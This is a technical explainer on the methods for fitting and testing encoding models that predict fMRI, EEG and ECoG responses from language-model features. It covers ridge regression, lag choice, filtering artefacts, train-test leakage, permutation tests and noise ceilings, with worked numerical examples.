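A ridge penalty changes SᵀS to SᵀS + λI, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. If λI is much larger than SᵀS, the weights become proportional to the lagged covariances again, which brings back the blur, including the part before the stimulus.

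Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, show how this could mislead a researcher. They used EEG from 20 people listening to piano melodies by Bach and at first tried no penalty below 0.1. The TRF contained a slow wave that began before 0 ms, which could be mistaken for anticipation of the music. But the best penalty was the smallest they had tried, a sign that they needed to test smaller ones. When they tried much smaller values, the average prediction score rose from about 0.025 to 0.06, and the TRF became much faster, like those in earlier studies.

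### Fitting a separate regression at each lag

The fourth method keeps one row per word and fits a new regression for each time τ relative to the word's onset:

ŷ(i, τ) = Σ_d w(d, τ) × x(d, i)

Here x(d, i) is activation d for word i, and ŷ(i, τ) is the predicted signal τ milliseconds after that word begins. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* fitted such a model for every combination of electrode, lag and layer, including all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.

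Each regression has only 1,600 columns, compared with about 5,000 rows for a half-hour podcast. The result is a curve of brain score against time, which can be used to study when a model's information becomes useful for predicting the signal.

However, fitting a separate regression at each lag doesn't isolate overlapping responses. At normal speaking speed, the signal 400 ms after a word's onset usually contains some response to the next word. An FIR model or a TRF fits all the lags together, so it can assign each part of the signal to the right moment. With separate regressions, a word's embedding can score well because it resembles the embedding of a neighbouring word. A good score at some lag therefore doesn't establish that the brain is responding to that word at that time. This matters most for scores before a word begins, which some researchers take as evidence that the brain predicts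 upcoming words.

Averaging over a time window adds to the ambiguity. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* decoded words from ECoG in windows of 625 ms. The window labelled 150 ms runs from 162.5 ms before the word's onset to 462.5 ms after it. Only windows centred at least 312.5 ms before the onset lie entirely before it.

### Choosing the range of lags

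For fMRI with a 2-second TR, delays of one to four TRs cover the period from 2 to 8 seconds after the stimulus, around the peak of the response. Kolling and Toneva used these delays with LLaMA2-7B in 2026. With a 1-second TR, covering the same period requires seven delays. The Gallant Lab advises trying other ranges, since the best range depends on the experiment and the brain area.

For EEG, Crosse and colleagues suggest lags of about 0 to 300 ms for responses in the cortex and 0 to 10 ms for the brainstem. They use a wider range, such as −100 to 400 ms, to inspect the weights. Since the brain can't respond to a sound before it arrives, the weights before zero show how large weights get from noise alone. To predict new data, they refit the model with the narrower range, because each weight depends on the other lags in the regression. In the toolbox paper, the researchers also fitted an extra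 50 ms at each end of the range, where the weights are unreliable.

These ranges come mostly from work on the sound of speech. The N400, an EEG response to words that fit their context poorly, peaks about 400 ms after the word begins, so a range of 0 to 300 ms would miss most of it. Studies of surprisal or embeddings therefore need longer lags. For responses to films, *Semantic novelty modulates neural responses to visual change across the human brain* used lags from −0.5 to 3 seconds.

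A wider range of lags often improves predictions, but it adds columns and can hide an effect that occurs only at certain lags. For example, if two groups differ only in their late responses, their scores over the whole range may barely differ. Crosse and colleagues suggest scoring early lags (0 to 150 ms) and late lags (150 to 300 ms) separately. The analyst should choose the range using earlier studies or the training data, because choosing the range that scores best on the test data inflates the score.

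### Reading the weights when features are correlated

*Eelbrain, a Python toolkit for time-continuous analysis with temporal response functions* describes how a TRF model with several features divides the brain signal into a separate response for each. In the film study, the features were motion, cuts between shots and the viewer's eye movements. Viewers often move their eyes after a cut, so the response estimated from cuts alone would include some of the response to eye movements. The researchers fitted all three features together to remove this overlap. This works only for features in the model. If loudness affects the signal but is left out, the estimated response to any feature that rises and falls with loudness will include some of the response to loudness.

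An important feature can have a small weight. If two columns are identical, ridge regression gives each half the weight. Removing features one at a time can also understate their importance. Kolling and Toneva's 65 properties of meaning had an average absolute correlation of 0.23 with one another. They measured how much of the variance in brain activity the properties and LLaMA2-7B could both explain. Removing any single property lowered this shared variance by about 3% at most, because related properties supplied much of the same information. Removing the 20 most influential properties together lowered it by 27%, although their separate effects added up to 17%.

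The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. Doubling a feature's values halves its weight, so a difference in weights between two groups may reflect only how the analyst scaled the data.

Weights also mean little when the model predicts poorly. Crosse and colleagues simulated EEG from a TRF they had chosen, added noise and tried to recover the TRF. The closer the prediction score came to chance, the less the estimated weights resembled the true ones. They therefore recommend checking the score on held-out data before interpreting any weights.

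### Filters that move activity earlier

Analysts filter EEG and MEG recordings to remove slow drifts and fast noise. A filter that uses only past samples delays the signal, so many analysts run it forwards and then backwards to cancel the delay. This "zero-phase" filter keeps peaks in place, but it also uses later samples to compute each value. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review of EEG combined with magnetic brain stimulation, warns that such filters can therefore create artefacts before an event as well as after it.

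Researchers have disagreed about how much filtering distorts the measured onset of a response. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argued against any filtering in studies of response onset, because in simulated data it smeared the onset by tens or even hundreds of milliseconds. Widmann and Schröger (2012), in *Filter Effects and Filter Artifacts in the Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*, replied that the simulation used a badly designed filter and data with far too little noise. With better filters, the same onset appeared only about 4 to 12 ms early.

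That figure applies to low-pass filters, which remove fast noise. High-pass filters, which remove slow drifts, affect much longer stretches of the recording. *Decoding the Temporal Dynamics of Covert Spatial Attention Using Multivariate EEG Analysis* cites earlier work in which zero-phase high-pass filters with a cut-off of 0.3 Hz or more produced a false effect of opposite sign before the real one. Crosse and colleagues recommend zero-phase filters with cut-offs of 0.1 to 0.5 Hz for cooperative participants, a range that extends above 0.3 Hz. A study of activity before word onset would do better with a cut-off near 0.1 Hz.

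The attention study used a cut-off of 0.05 Hz and tested its filters on simulated signals first. To test an encoding model the same way, the analyst simulates a response that starts at zero lag, filters and fits it exactly like the real data, and checks how far the weights spread to negative lags. The test should include any smoothing of the weights. The film study smoothed its TRFs with a bell-shaped window whose standard deviation was 53 ms, enough to make a response that starts at zero lag appear to start roughly 100 ms earlier.

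Causal filters use only past samples, so they can't make activity appear earlier than it occurred. But they do delay it. Widmann and Schröger point out that filters designed to keep the delay short shift different frequencies by different amounts, which is hard to undo. These drawbacks are acceptable when the conclusion depends on a few milliseconds. *Auditory Brainstem Responses to Continuous Natural Speech in Human Listeners* recommends causal filters because a zero-phase filter could spread a cortical response at 25 ms back to around 6 ms, where it would look like brainstem activity.

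### Picking the best of many lags

A researcher who tests 20 lags at the 5% level has up to a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Neighbouring lags give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5%. The highest of the 20 scores will also tend to be too high, because a score is more likely to be the highest if chance has raised it.

One correction compares real scores with the highest scores that chance produces. The researcher pairs the recordings with the wrong stretches of the stimulus, computes the score at every lag and keeps only the highest. The researcher repeats this many times, and a real score counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maximum scores. Crosse and colleagues apply the same principle to TRF weights in their worked example. *Shared computational principles* used a less strict correction when it compared two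 decoders at each lag, limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 1%.

An FIR model avoids the problem as long as the researcher reports one held-out score for all delays together. The problem returns if they test each delay separately, because every extra time point is another test to correct for, as *Finite Impulse Response (FIR)* in Andy's Brain Book notes. Comparing AI models by their best lags is fair only if the researcher tried the same lags for all of them, since a model tested at more lags has more chances of a lucky score.

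## Fitting the regression and testing it on unseen data

Ordinary least squares finds the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data. When the feature matrix has more columns than rows, as it does with four delayed copies of a GPT-2 XL layer and a ten-minute story, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Software usually returns the set with the smallest weights, but Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that this solution is typically unstable. When they used GPT-2 XL to predict brain responses to held-out text, regression with a penalty on large weights scored higher than least squares, whichever way they pooled the tokens.

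### Ridge regression

The usual penalised method is ridge regression, which looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − Xw)² + λΣw²

The first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty, whose strength is λ. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

which for a single feature reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ).

Take x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = (−2, 0, 2). Then Σxy = 4 and Σx² = 2, so the weight is 4/2 = 2 without a penalty and 4/(2 + 2) = 1 with a penalty strength of 2. A weight of 2 fits the data perfectly, but its penalty term is 2 × 2² = 8. With a weight of 1, the squared error and the penalty term are 2 each, and their total of 4 is the lowest possible.

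Shrinking the weight does only harm in this example because the data contain no noise. It helps with real recordings because ridge shrinks the least reliable parts of the fit the most. The columns of a feature matrix vary together along certain directions. If the sum of squares along one direction is σ, ridge keeps a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of the least-squares fit there. With λ = 10, it keeps 91% of the fit where σ is 100 and 9% where σ is 1. When the features hardly vary along a direction, there is little data for estimating its weight, so most of what ridge removes there is noise.

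Ridge is also fast. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, note that one matrix inversion can be used for all 100,000 or so voxels, because every voxel has the same features. The lasso, another popular penalised method, has to solve a separate regression problem for each voxel.

### Choosing the penalty by nested cross-validation

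If λ is too small, the regression fits noise, and if it is too large, the regression underuses good features. Researchers can't choose λ by the error on the training data, because that error is always lowest with no penalty. Choosing it by the score on the test data would inflate that score. They therefore choose it using a separate set of data, the validation set.

When recordings are short, they rotate these roles, a procedure called nested cross-validation. Hadidi and colleagues applied it to fMRI recordings of people listening to eight stories:

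1. Hold out one story as the test set.
2. Hold out one of the other seven as the validation set, fit the regression to the remaining six with each of 26 penalties, and score each fit on the validation story.
3. Repeat step 2 with each of the seven as the validation story, and pick the penalty with the best average score.
4. Refit the regression to all seven stories with that penalty, and score it on the test story.
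5. Repeat everything with each of the eight stories as the test set, and average the eight scores.

This takes nearly 1,500 regressions for every brain region. The penalty may differ between the eight rounds, so the final average measures how well the whole procedure works rather than one set of weights. Studies with a separate test story, such as LeBel and colleagues' study, need only steps 2 to 4.

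The analyst can choose one penalty for the whole brain or one for each voxel. Separate penalties account for some voxels being much noisier than others, but with little data, the penalty chosen for any one voxel is unreliable.

### Banded ridge for groups of different sizes

Researchers often combine features of different kinds, such as 6,400 columns from GPT-2 XL and four delayed copies of word rate. Using a single ridge penalty for all of them favors the larger group. Ridge gives identical columns equal weights, so if the same signal appears in one column of the small group and 100 columns of the large one, the large group receives 99% of the weight. A penalty strong enough for thousands of columns may also shrink the weights on word rate far too much. The language model then appears to explain brain activity that word rate explains just as well.

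Banded ridge regression gives each group b its own penalty:

Σ(y − Σ_b X_b w_b)² + Σ_b λ_b Σw_b²

*Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) describes a simple way to compute this. The analyst divides every column in a group by √λ_b, joins the groups and runs ordinary ridge with a penalty of 1. The predictions are identical because shrinking a feature's values has the same effect as penalising its weight more. For the same reason, analysts standardise their columns before using ridge. Otherwise, how strongly each feature is penalised would depend on its units.

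Besides size, *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists four reasons to use separate penalties: differences in units, sparsity, how strongly the columns correlate and how well they predict the brain.

If a group of features doesn't help to predict the validation data, banded ridge can effectively remove it by giving it a very large penalty. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an earlier study of people watching films, in which labels for objects and actions predicted activity even in early visual areas. Those areas respond to simple visual properties, but certain objects tend to appear with certain kinds of motion. When the researchers added motion features and used banded ridge, the regression effectively removed the labels in early visual areas and the motion features in areas that respond to object categories.

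Dupré la Tour and colleagues then tried 22 groups of features on another film data set. In most of the best-predicted voxels, ordinary ridge spread its predictions over the equivalent of 2.4 to 10.3 groups, compared with 1.0 to 3.7 for banded ridge. Banded ridge also predicted new data better. But when two groups carry the same information, the choice between them can depend on details such as where the search for penalties starts, so a region may still represent the information in a group that banded ridge drops.

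The number of penalty combinations to search grows quickly with the number of feature groups. With 18 candidate penalties per group, two groups give 324 combinations, and 22 groups give about 4 × 10²⁷. Analysts therefore sample combinations at random when there are more than a few groups. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) used 500 rounds of random search for three main groups of features.

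### Reducing the number of columns first

Ridge can handle more columns than rows, but analysts sometimes first reduce the number of columns with principal component analysis (PCA), either to shrink very large feature matrices or to compare models of different widths. PCA resembles an abrupt form of ridge because it drops directions in which the features vary little, while ridge only shrinks their contribution.

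The loss is often small because the columns overlap heavily. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) used about 6,700 features of meaning taken from a language model and estimated that they varied along only about 1,200 effective dimensions. But PCA keeps whatever varies most in the model's activations, which may not be what best predicts the brain recording. Low-rank regression instead chooses the combinations of columns that best predict the recording.

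### Why shuffled splits leak information

Neighbouring fMRI volumes resemble each other, partly because the blood response to a word lasts for several volumes. Drowsiness, breathing and slow scanner drifts, which are unrelated to the story, add to this temporal autocorrelation.

A shuffled split, which assigns single volumes at random, can put volume 101 in the test set and volumes 100 and 102 in the training set. If a voxel's signal is 0.8 at volume 100 and 1.0 at volume 102, then 0.9 will usually be a close estimate for volume 101. The regression can predict that value if the three volumes have similar rows in the feature matrix. Rows from a language model are similar because they depend on much of the same preceding text. The prediction can therefore be close even if the signal rose because the listener was getting sleepy and not because of the story.

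The leak can be very large. Suppose a signal's correlation with itself is 0.8 one step away and is multiplied by 0.8 for each further step. The two neighbours of a missing value then predict it with a correlation of 0.88, without any information about the stimulus. A single value ten steps away predicts it with a correlation of only 0.11.

Contiguous splits hold out whole stretches of the recording, so most test points have no close neighbours in the training set. Test points at the edges still do, so many analysts discard a few volumes at each boundary. On two story-listening data sets, Binhuraib and colleagues found that shuffled splits gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and that trimming the boundaries lowered the scores a little further.

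Their toolkit also tests for this leak directly, using artificial features that contain no information about the stimulus. The similarity between rows i and j of these features is exp(−|i − j|/ℓ), which depends only on their distance in time, and ℓ sets how fast it fades. If these features predict the test data, the split is leaking. Most studies that compare language models with brains use contiguous splits, but Hadidi and colleagues showed that shuffled splits had produced some influential false results.

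The leak is more serious in some experiments than in others. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) tested ten models on recordings from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen with light shone through the skull. The models classified separate trials rather than predicting a continuous signal. Contiguous splits lowered each model's average accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, and the same model still ranked first. These splits also left some test sets with an uneven mix of categories, which may explain part of this small drop.

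Longer blocks leak less information between training and test data, but they also put more time between the two, which is a disadvantage if the recording itself changes, for example because an electrode shifts. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from animals, uses five-minute blocks with 20-second gaps for one of its sets of tasks.

Another approach is to estimate one brain response per sentence instead of one per volume. Fodor (2025) did this for stories when reanalysing six fMRI data sets in *How well do language models describe the brain*. But consecutive sentences are still close in time, so this prevents leakage only if they also go into the same fold (portion of the data).

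### Stricter tests

A contiguous test block from the middle of a story has the same speaker, characters and subject as the training data on either side, so the regression may have learned only how this listener responds to this story. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase calls contiguous splits a good baseline and suggests several more demanding tests.

The next step is to test on a new story. Huth and colleagues did this in 2016, and *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment* held out six or seven stories at a time. The researcher has to make sure the story appears nowhere in the training set. *CoupleFlow* (2026) used EEG to tell which of several competing voices a person was listening to. Most earlier work on the same recordings had held out whole trials but left other trials with the same stories in the training set.

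Test material can also be more or less new. One data set that Hadidi and colleagues used comes from two experiments, each with short passages on its own set of 24 topics. They never split a passage between training and test, but they deliberately kept other passages on the test passages' topics in the training set. Their scores therefore measure how well the regression generalises to new passages on familiar topics. Holding out entire topics would have been a harder test.

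Two stories in the same language still share most of their common words. A regression could do well by learning the average response to each of those words, without capturing how similar meanings produce similar responses. To rule this out, researchers can put every occurrence of a word in the same fold, so that the test words never appear in training. Nastase cites a 2024 ECoG study that tested its model on words absent from training. The method suits recordings with one row per word, but it is hard to apply to fMRI, where almost every volume includes the response to some very common word.

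Holding out words can also bring back the earlier problem, because the test words are scattered among training words spoken less than a second before or after. A careful test is to hold out a stretch of the recording and also remove its words from the training data, but this quickly reduces the amount of data left for training.

The strictest of these tests is to predict the responses of a new person. A voxel in one brain has no exact counterpart in another, so the researcher first has to map the brains into a common space or average over larger regions. The new person should also hear a new story, because if the training participants heard the same story, the regression can partly reproduce their responses to it.

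Most fMRI encoding studies fit a separate regression for each person and treat every participant as a replication of the experiment, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend in their tutorial. If the result holds in each participant, the features help predict activity in all of those brains, but the weights may still differ between them.

### Other ways the test data can leak

Standardising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the analyst computes these from the whole data set before splitting it, the training features contain some information about the test features. The effect is usually small, and the analyst can easily avoid it by computing both numbers from the training set and applying them to the test set. Nastase noticed the mistake in a draft of Hadidi and colleagues' paper, and the published version standardises within each training set.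 The same rule applies to PCA and any other step that learns from the data.

A filter that removes slow drifts combines each value with others a minute or more away, so it can also carry information between training and test data from the same scan. Assigning each whole scan to either training or testing, and filtering each scan separately, prevents this.

A language model's context window can also cross the boundary between training and test data. If the test block starts at word 1,000 and the model receives 512 tokens of context, the vectors for the first few hundred test words also depend on text from the training set. Clearing the context at the boundary prevents this but leaves the first test words with almost no context. Testing on a separate story avoids both problems. Hadidi and colleagues found that an influential earlier study had accidentally included text from other passages on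 the same topic in the model's context, so even passages that looked separate could share information.

Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates that score, as choosing the best lag does. Suppose all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL have a true score of 0.10, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.02. If the layers varied independently, the best one would score about 0.14 on average. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the inflation is smaller, but a model with more layers still has more chances of a high score by luck. Choosing the layer on the validation data, as with the penalty, avoids this inflation.

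Hadidi and colleagues chose layers on the test set to match the study they were checking. To keep the comparison fair, they gave their simple baseline models as many candidate settings as GPT-2 XL has layers. They also repeated the analysis with validation data and got nearly identical results.

### How much information an autocorrelated recording contains

Even without leakage between training and test data, autocorrelation makes a score less certain. Two slowly changing signals can drift in the same direction for a while by chance, and a few such stretches are enough to produce a sizeable correlation. The standard significance test assumes independent time points, so it underestimates how often this happens.

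A correction from 1935 by the statistician Maurice Bartlett, which Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, compare with later methods, replaces the number of time points n with an effective number:

n_eff = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a and b are the correlations of each signal with itself one step later. For a recorded and a predicted signal of 300 time points each, with a = b = 0.8, this gives 300 × 0.36/1.64, or about 66. The signals tell us about as much about their correlation as 66 independent pairs of values would, so the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from about 0.11 to 0.24. An analyst who used the lower threshold would get a false positive about 36% of the time instead of 5%.

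This matters only if both signals are autocorrelated. If b is 0, the effective number stays at 300, however slowly the other signal changes.

Afyouni and colleagues found errors of this size in real data. They correlated the resting activity of one brain region in one person with 114 regions in a different person, so any relationship had to be due to chance. About 40 of the 114 regions were significant under the standard test, when about six would be expected. After they applied their own correction for autocorrelation, three were still significant.

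Bartlett's formula applies only if the autocorrelation falls off geometrically (0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on) and the two signals are truly unrelated. A more general version adds up the products of the two autocorrelations at every lag k:

n_eff = n / (1 + 2Σₖ(1 − k/n)aₖbₖ)

Estimates at long lags are very noisy, and the formula can produce a negative variance for the correlation. When this happens, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* follows common practice and uses the variance for independent time points instead.

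### Permutation tests

Instead of relying on a formula, researchers can measure how high scores get by chance. They break the link in time between prediction and recording, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If R is the number of repetitions and c is the number of chance scores at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + c) / (R + 1)

With 999 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

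Shuffling individual time points would destroy the autocorrelation as well as the link, so the chance scores would be too low. Three common methods break the link but keep most of the autocorrelation.

A circular shift moves one signal along in time and wraps the end round to the beginning, so A B C D E F becomes E F A B C D. Everything except the join stays intact. Very small shifts leave the signals almost aligned, so *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) uses only shifts of at least 30 steps in either direction. With 300 time points, this leaves 241 possible shifts, and neighbouring shifts give similar scores. The signal must also behave the same way throughout, because a drift from low to high creates a sudden jump at the join. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proposes a more cautious rule. With shifts of up to 99 steps each way, the real score must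 be among the top 5 of the 199 scores to be significant at the 5% level, whereas the usual rule would accept roughly the top 10.

Phase randomisation breaks a signal into sine waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them back together. This preserves the autocorrelation, which depends only on the strength of each wave, and the researcher can generate as many artificial signals as needed. But sharp events such as the onset of a sound disappear, because they depend on many waves peaking together.

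Block permutation, which LeBel and colleagues used, cuts the signal into blocks and shuffles them. Cutting 300 volumes into 30 blocks of ten preserves the autocorrelation within each block but loses it where the blocks join. Longer blocks preserve more autocorrelation but allow fewer distinct arrangements.

In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on EEG from 121 people listening to a story of nearly 15 minutes. They reconstructed features of the speech from the EEG and scored the reconstructions in short windows. For 5-second windows, shuffling single time points gave by far the narrowest range of chance scores. Circular shifts gave chance scores that didn't average zero, because many shifted signals were still partly aligned. They calculated that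 getting 100 independent shifts of the speech's loudness would require a window of at least 4.25 minutes.

They preferred to pair each reconstruction with a real stretch of speech from elsewhere in the story. This keeps the sharp onsets and reflects how much natural speech varies from moment to moment. However, it needs a long recording, and they warn that it can fail for blood-oxygen signals, whose autocorrelation lasts much longer than EEG's.

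The same data show why a raw correlation can mislead. Geirnaert and colleagues tested eight features, and one of the highest correlations came from the loudness of the speech, filtered to keep only fluctuations between 1 and 1.1 Hz. A signal that narrow is almost a pure sine wave. It contains almost no information about the speech, but it is easy to reconstruct, and its chance correlations are also high.

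Permuting the predictions after fitting can't reveal that information leaked between the training and test data. The leaked information links each prediction to its own moment in the recording, and permutation breaks this link along with the genuine one, so a score inflated by leakage looks highly significant. To detect the leak, researchers have to run meaningless features through the whole procedure, including the fitting. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) included random features with matched autocorrelation among its controls, and compared each language model with whichever control scored highest.

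### Correcting for thousands of voxels

If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels at the 5% level, about 5,000 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0000005. This threshold makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects.

Most encoding studies instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m voxels from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. It accepts every voxel up to the last one whose p-value falls under its limit. For five voxels with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.01 to all five and accept only the first.

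These corrections require very small p-values, which take many permutations to estimate. With 999 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For 100,000 voxels, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then accepts either no voxels or at least 2,000, because its limit reaches 0.001 only at the 2,000th-smallest p-value. Geirnaert and colleagues reduce the computation by transforming the chance correlations to stretch values near −1 and 1, then fitting a normal curve to them. Their significance thresholds were within about 0.5% of the true ones on average. However, a p-value of one in two million lies much further out in the tail, where the curve may fit less well.

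Another solution is to shift or permute all voxels together and keep only the highest score in the brain each time, as in the correction for testing many lags. This accounts for the similarity between neighbouring voxels, and 999 permutations are enough to set a threshold at the 5% level.

Researchers can also test across participants, who, unlike time points, are independent of each other. The number of participants then limits how significant a result can be. With five participants, the smallest p-value a one-sided rank-based test can give is 1/32, or about 0.03, when all five show the same effect. Within one person, by contrast, hours of data can make a correlation significant in a single voxel even if it is too small to matter. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore advise reporting the size of every effect along with its significance.

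## Judging a score against the noise in the recording

A brain score of 0.3 can be nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on how noisy the recording is. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, estimated that the best possible model would score 0.32 on a widely used set of fMRI responses to short passages, so 0.3 is an excellent score on those data. If the best possible score were 0.9, a model scoring 0.3 would miss most of the activity it could have predicted.

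Raw scores are often low even for the best models. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that won Algonauts 2025, a competition to predict fMRI responses to films. The model beat more than 260 teams with an average correlation of 0.21. We can't tell from this score alone how much better a model could have done.

The noise ceiling is the highest score that any model could reach. To estimate it, researchers usually present the same stimulus in several trials and measure how consistently the brain responds.

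### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a voxel's response in each trial is the sum of a signal that is the same in every trial and noise that is unrelated across trials. Let S be the variance of the signal over the recording, N the variance of the noise and n the number of trials. Averaging the trials keeps the signal and divides the noise variance by n, so the averaged response has variance S + N/n.

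The best a model can do is to predict the signal exactly. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no other function of the stimulus can correlate more strongly with the response. Since the noise is unrelated to the signal, the covariance between the signal and the averaged response is S. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the ceiling:

ceiling = S / √(S × (S + N/n)) = √(S / (S + N/n))

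With a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 4 and 4 trials, the ceiling is √(1/2), or 0.71. It would be 0.45 for a single trial and 0.89 for an average of 16. A model's score can therefore rise just because the researchers recorded more trials, so the ceiling has to be calculated for the same number of trials as the data used to score the model.

Researchers don't know S and N in advance, but they can estimate the ceiling by splitting the trials into two halves, averaging each half and correlating the two averages. In the example, each average of two trials has a noise variance of 2, so the split-half correlation is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. This is too low for the full data, because an average of four trials is less noisy than an average of two. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published in 1910 to deal with noise in mental tests, corrects for the difference:

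reliability = 2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.33) / 1.33 = 0.5

The reliability is the share of the averaged response's variance that comes from the signal. Its square root is the ceiling, 0.71 again.

### Confusing reliability with the highest possible correlation

Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) point out in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain* that if a recording's reliability is 0.5, a perfect model could explain at most half the variance. The 0.5 is easy to mistake for the highest possible correlation, because researchers calculate reliability from a correlation. The paper's review of the literature suggests that most researchers who use split-half reliability as a ceiling make this mistake, which makes models look closer to the ceiling than they are.

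Suppose a model in the example scores 0.35. Its correlation is 0.35/0.71, or 49%, of the ceiling, and it explains 0.35²/0.5, or 24.5%, of the explainable variance. Both figures are correct, as long as the researchers say which one they are reporting. Dividing 0.35 by 0.5 gives 70%, which is wrong on either scale. If the researchers also forget the Spearman–Brown correction and divide by 0.33, the model appears to reach 105%.

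D'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the ceiling with the square root, but then confused correlation with explained variance. Their model's normalised correlation averaged 0.54, and they wrote that it captured 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring 0.54 gives only about 30%. By contrast, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* divided correlations by the ceiling and explained variance by the squared ceiling.

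A model can easily beat an uncorrected ceiling. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came fourth in the same competition. The participants had watched one film, a nature documentary, twice. In most brain areas, the model's score was higher than the correlation between the responses to the two viewings. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because the recording of the second viewing is itself noisy. In the worked example, two single trials correlate at only 0.2, but a perfect model would score 0.45 on either.

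### Five ways to estimate the ceiling

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compared five common estimators of the noise ceiling, two for averaged trials and three for single trials. The table shows their results for the worked example, assuming a long recording.

| Estimator | Calculation | True ceiling | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Correlate the averages of two halves, apply Spearman–Brown and take the square root | 0.71 | 0.71 |
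| Across-trial variance | Find the share of the averaged response's variance that isn't noise and take the square root | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlate one trial with the average of the others | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlate one trial with the average of all trials, including itself | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Predict one trial from all voxels in the other trials, using regression | 0.45 | Depends on the other voxels |

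The across-trial variance method measures the noise directly, from how much the response varies between trials at each time point. In the example, this gives a noise variance of 4 for a single trial, so an average of four trials has a noise variance of 1. The averaged response has a total variance of 2, so half of its variance is signal, and a perfect model's expected correlation with it is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Antonello and colleagues used an equivalent formula, after playing the same test story to their participants ten times.

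Leave-one-out correlation is too low because the average of the other three trials still contains noise. Trial-to-mean correlation is too high because the average includes that trial's own noise. The gap narrows with more trials, and with 100 trials the leave-one-out estimate would be 0.44 and the trial-to-mean estimate 0.46.

EEG researchers often report a similar pair of bounds. In *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025), participants saw each test image 80 times, and the trials were split into two halves of 40. The lower bound was the correlation between the averages of the two halves, and the upper bound was the correlation between the average of one half and the average of all 80 trials. *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles* used the same method with ten repetitions. With the variances from the worked example,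 the bounds would be 0.91 and 0.98 for 80 repetitions, and 0.56 and 0.88 for ten. With ten repetitions, a model could therefore score between the bounds and still have much room to improve.

### When the response changes from trial to trial

The derivation assumed that the signal is identical in every trial. Maier and colleagues relax this assumption by treating the reproducible part of a voxel's response as a weighted sum of underlying signals. The weights are the same in every trial in what they call the homogeneous regime, and differ between trials in the heterogeneous regime.

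Weights usually differ when the trials come from different people, whose brains are not organised in exactly the same way. They can also differ within one person, for example between sessions or as the person becomes familiar with the stimulus.

If the weights are the same, the across-trial variance method gives the right ceiling for averaged trials, apart from errors that shrink as the recording gets longer. Split-half reliability does too, provided that the number of trials is even and all trials are equally noisy. If the weights differ, both underestimate the ceiling. For the across-trial variance method, Maier and colleagues derive

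estimate² = (S − V/(n − 1)) / (S + N/n)

where S is now the variance of the reproducible part of the averaged response, and V is the variance of the weights across trials, added up over the underlying signals. If V is 0.6 in the worked example, the estimate falls from 0.71 to 0.63. The error shrinks as the number of trials grows. Split-half reliability has the same error, apart from a usually small term that depends on how much the variances of the two halves differ.

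More trials don't solve the problem for single-trial ceilings. Both leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation approach the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine similarity between one trial's weights and the average weights. Suppose one listener's voxel follows only signal A, while the average listener's voxel follows signals A and B with weights of 4 and 3. The cosine similarity is 4/5, so even with infinitely many listeners, both estimates are 20% too low for this listener. A model fitted with a separate regression for each person can learn that person's weights and so score above the estimated ceiling.

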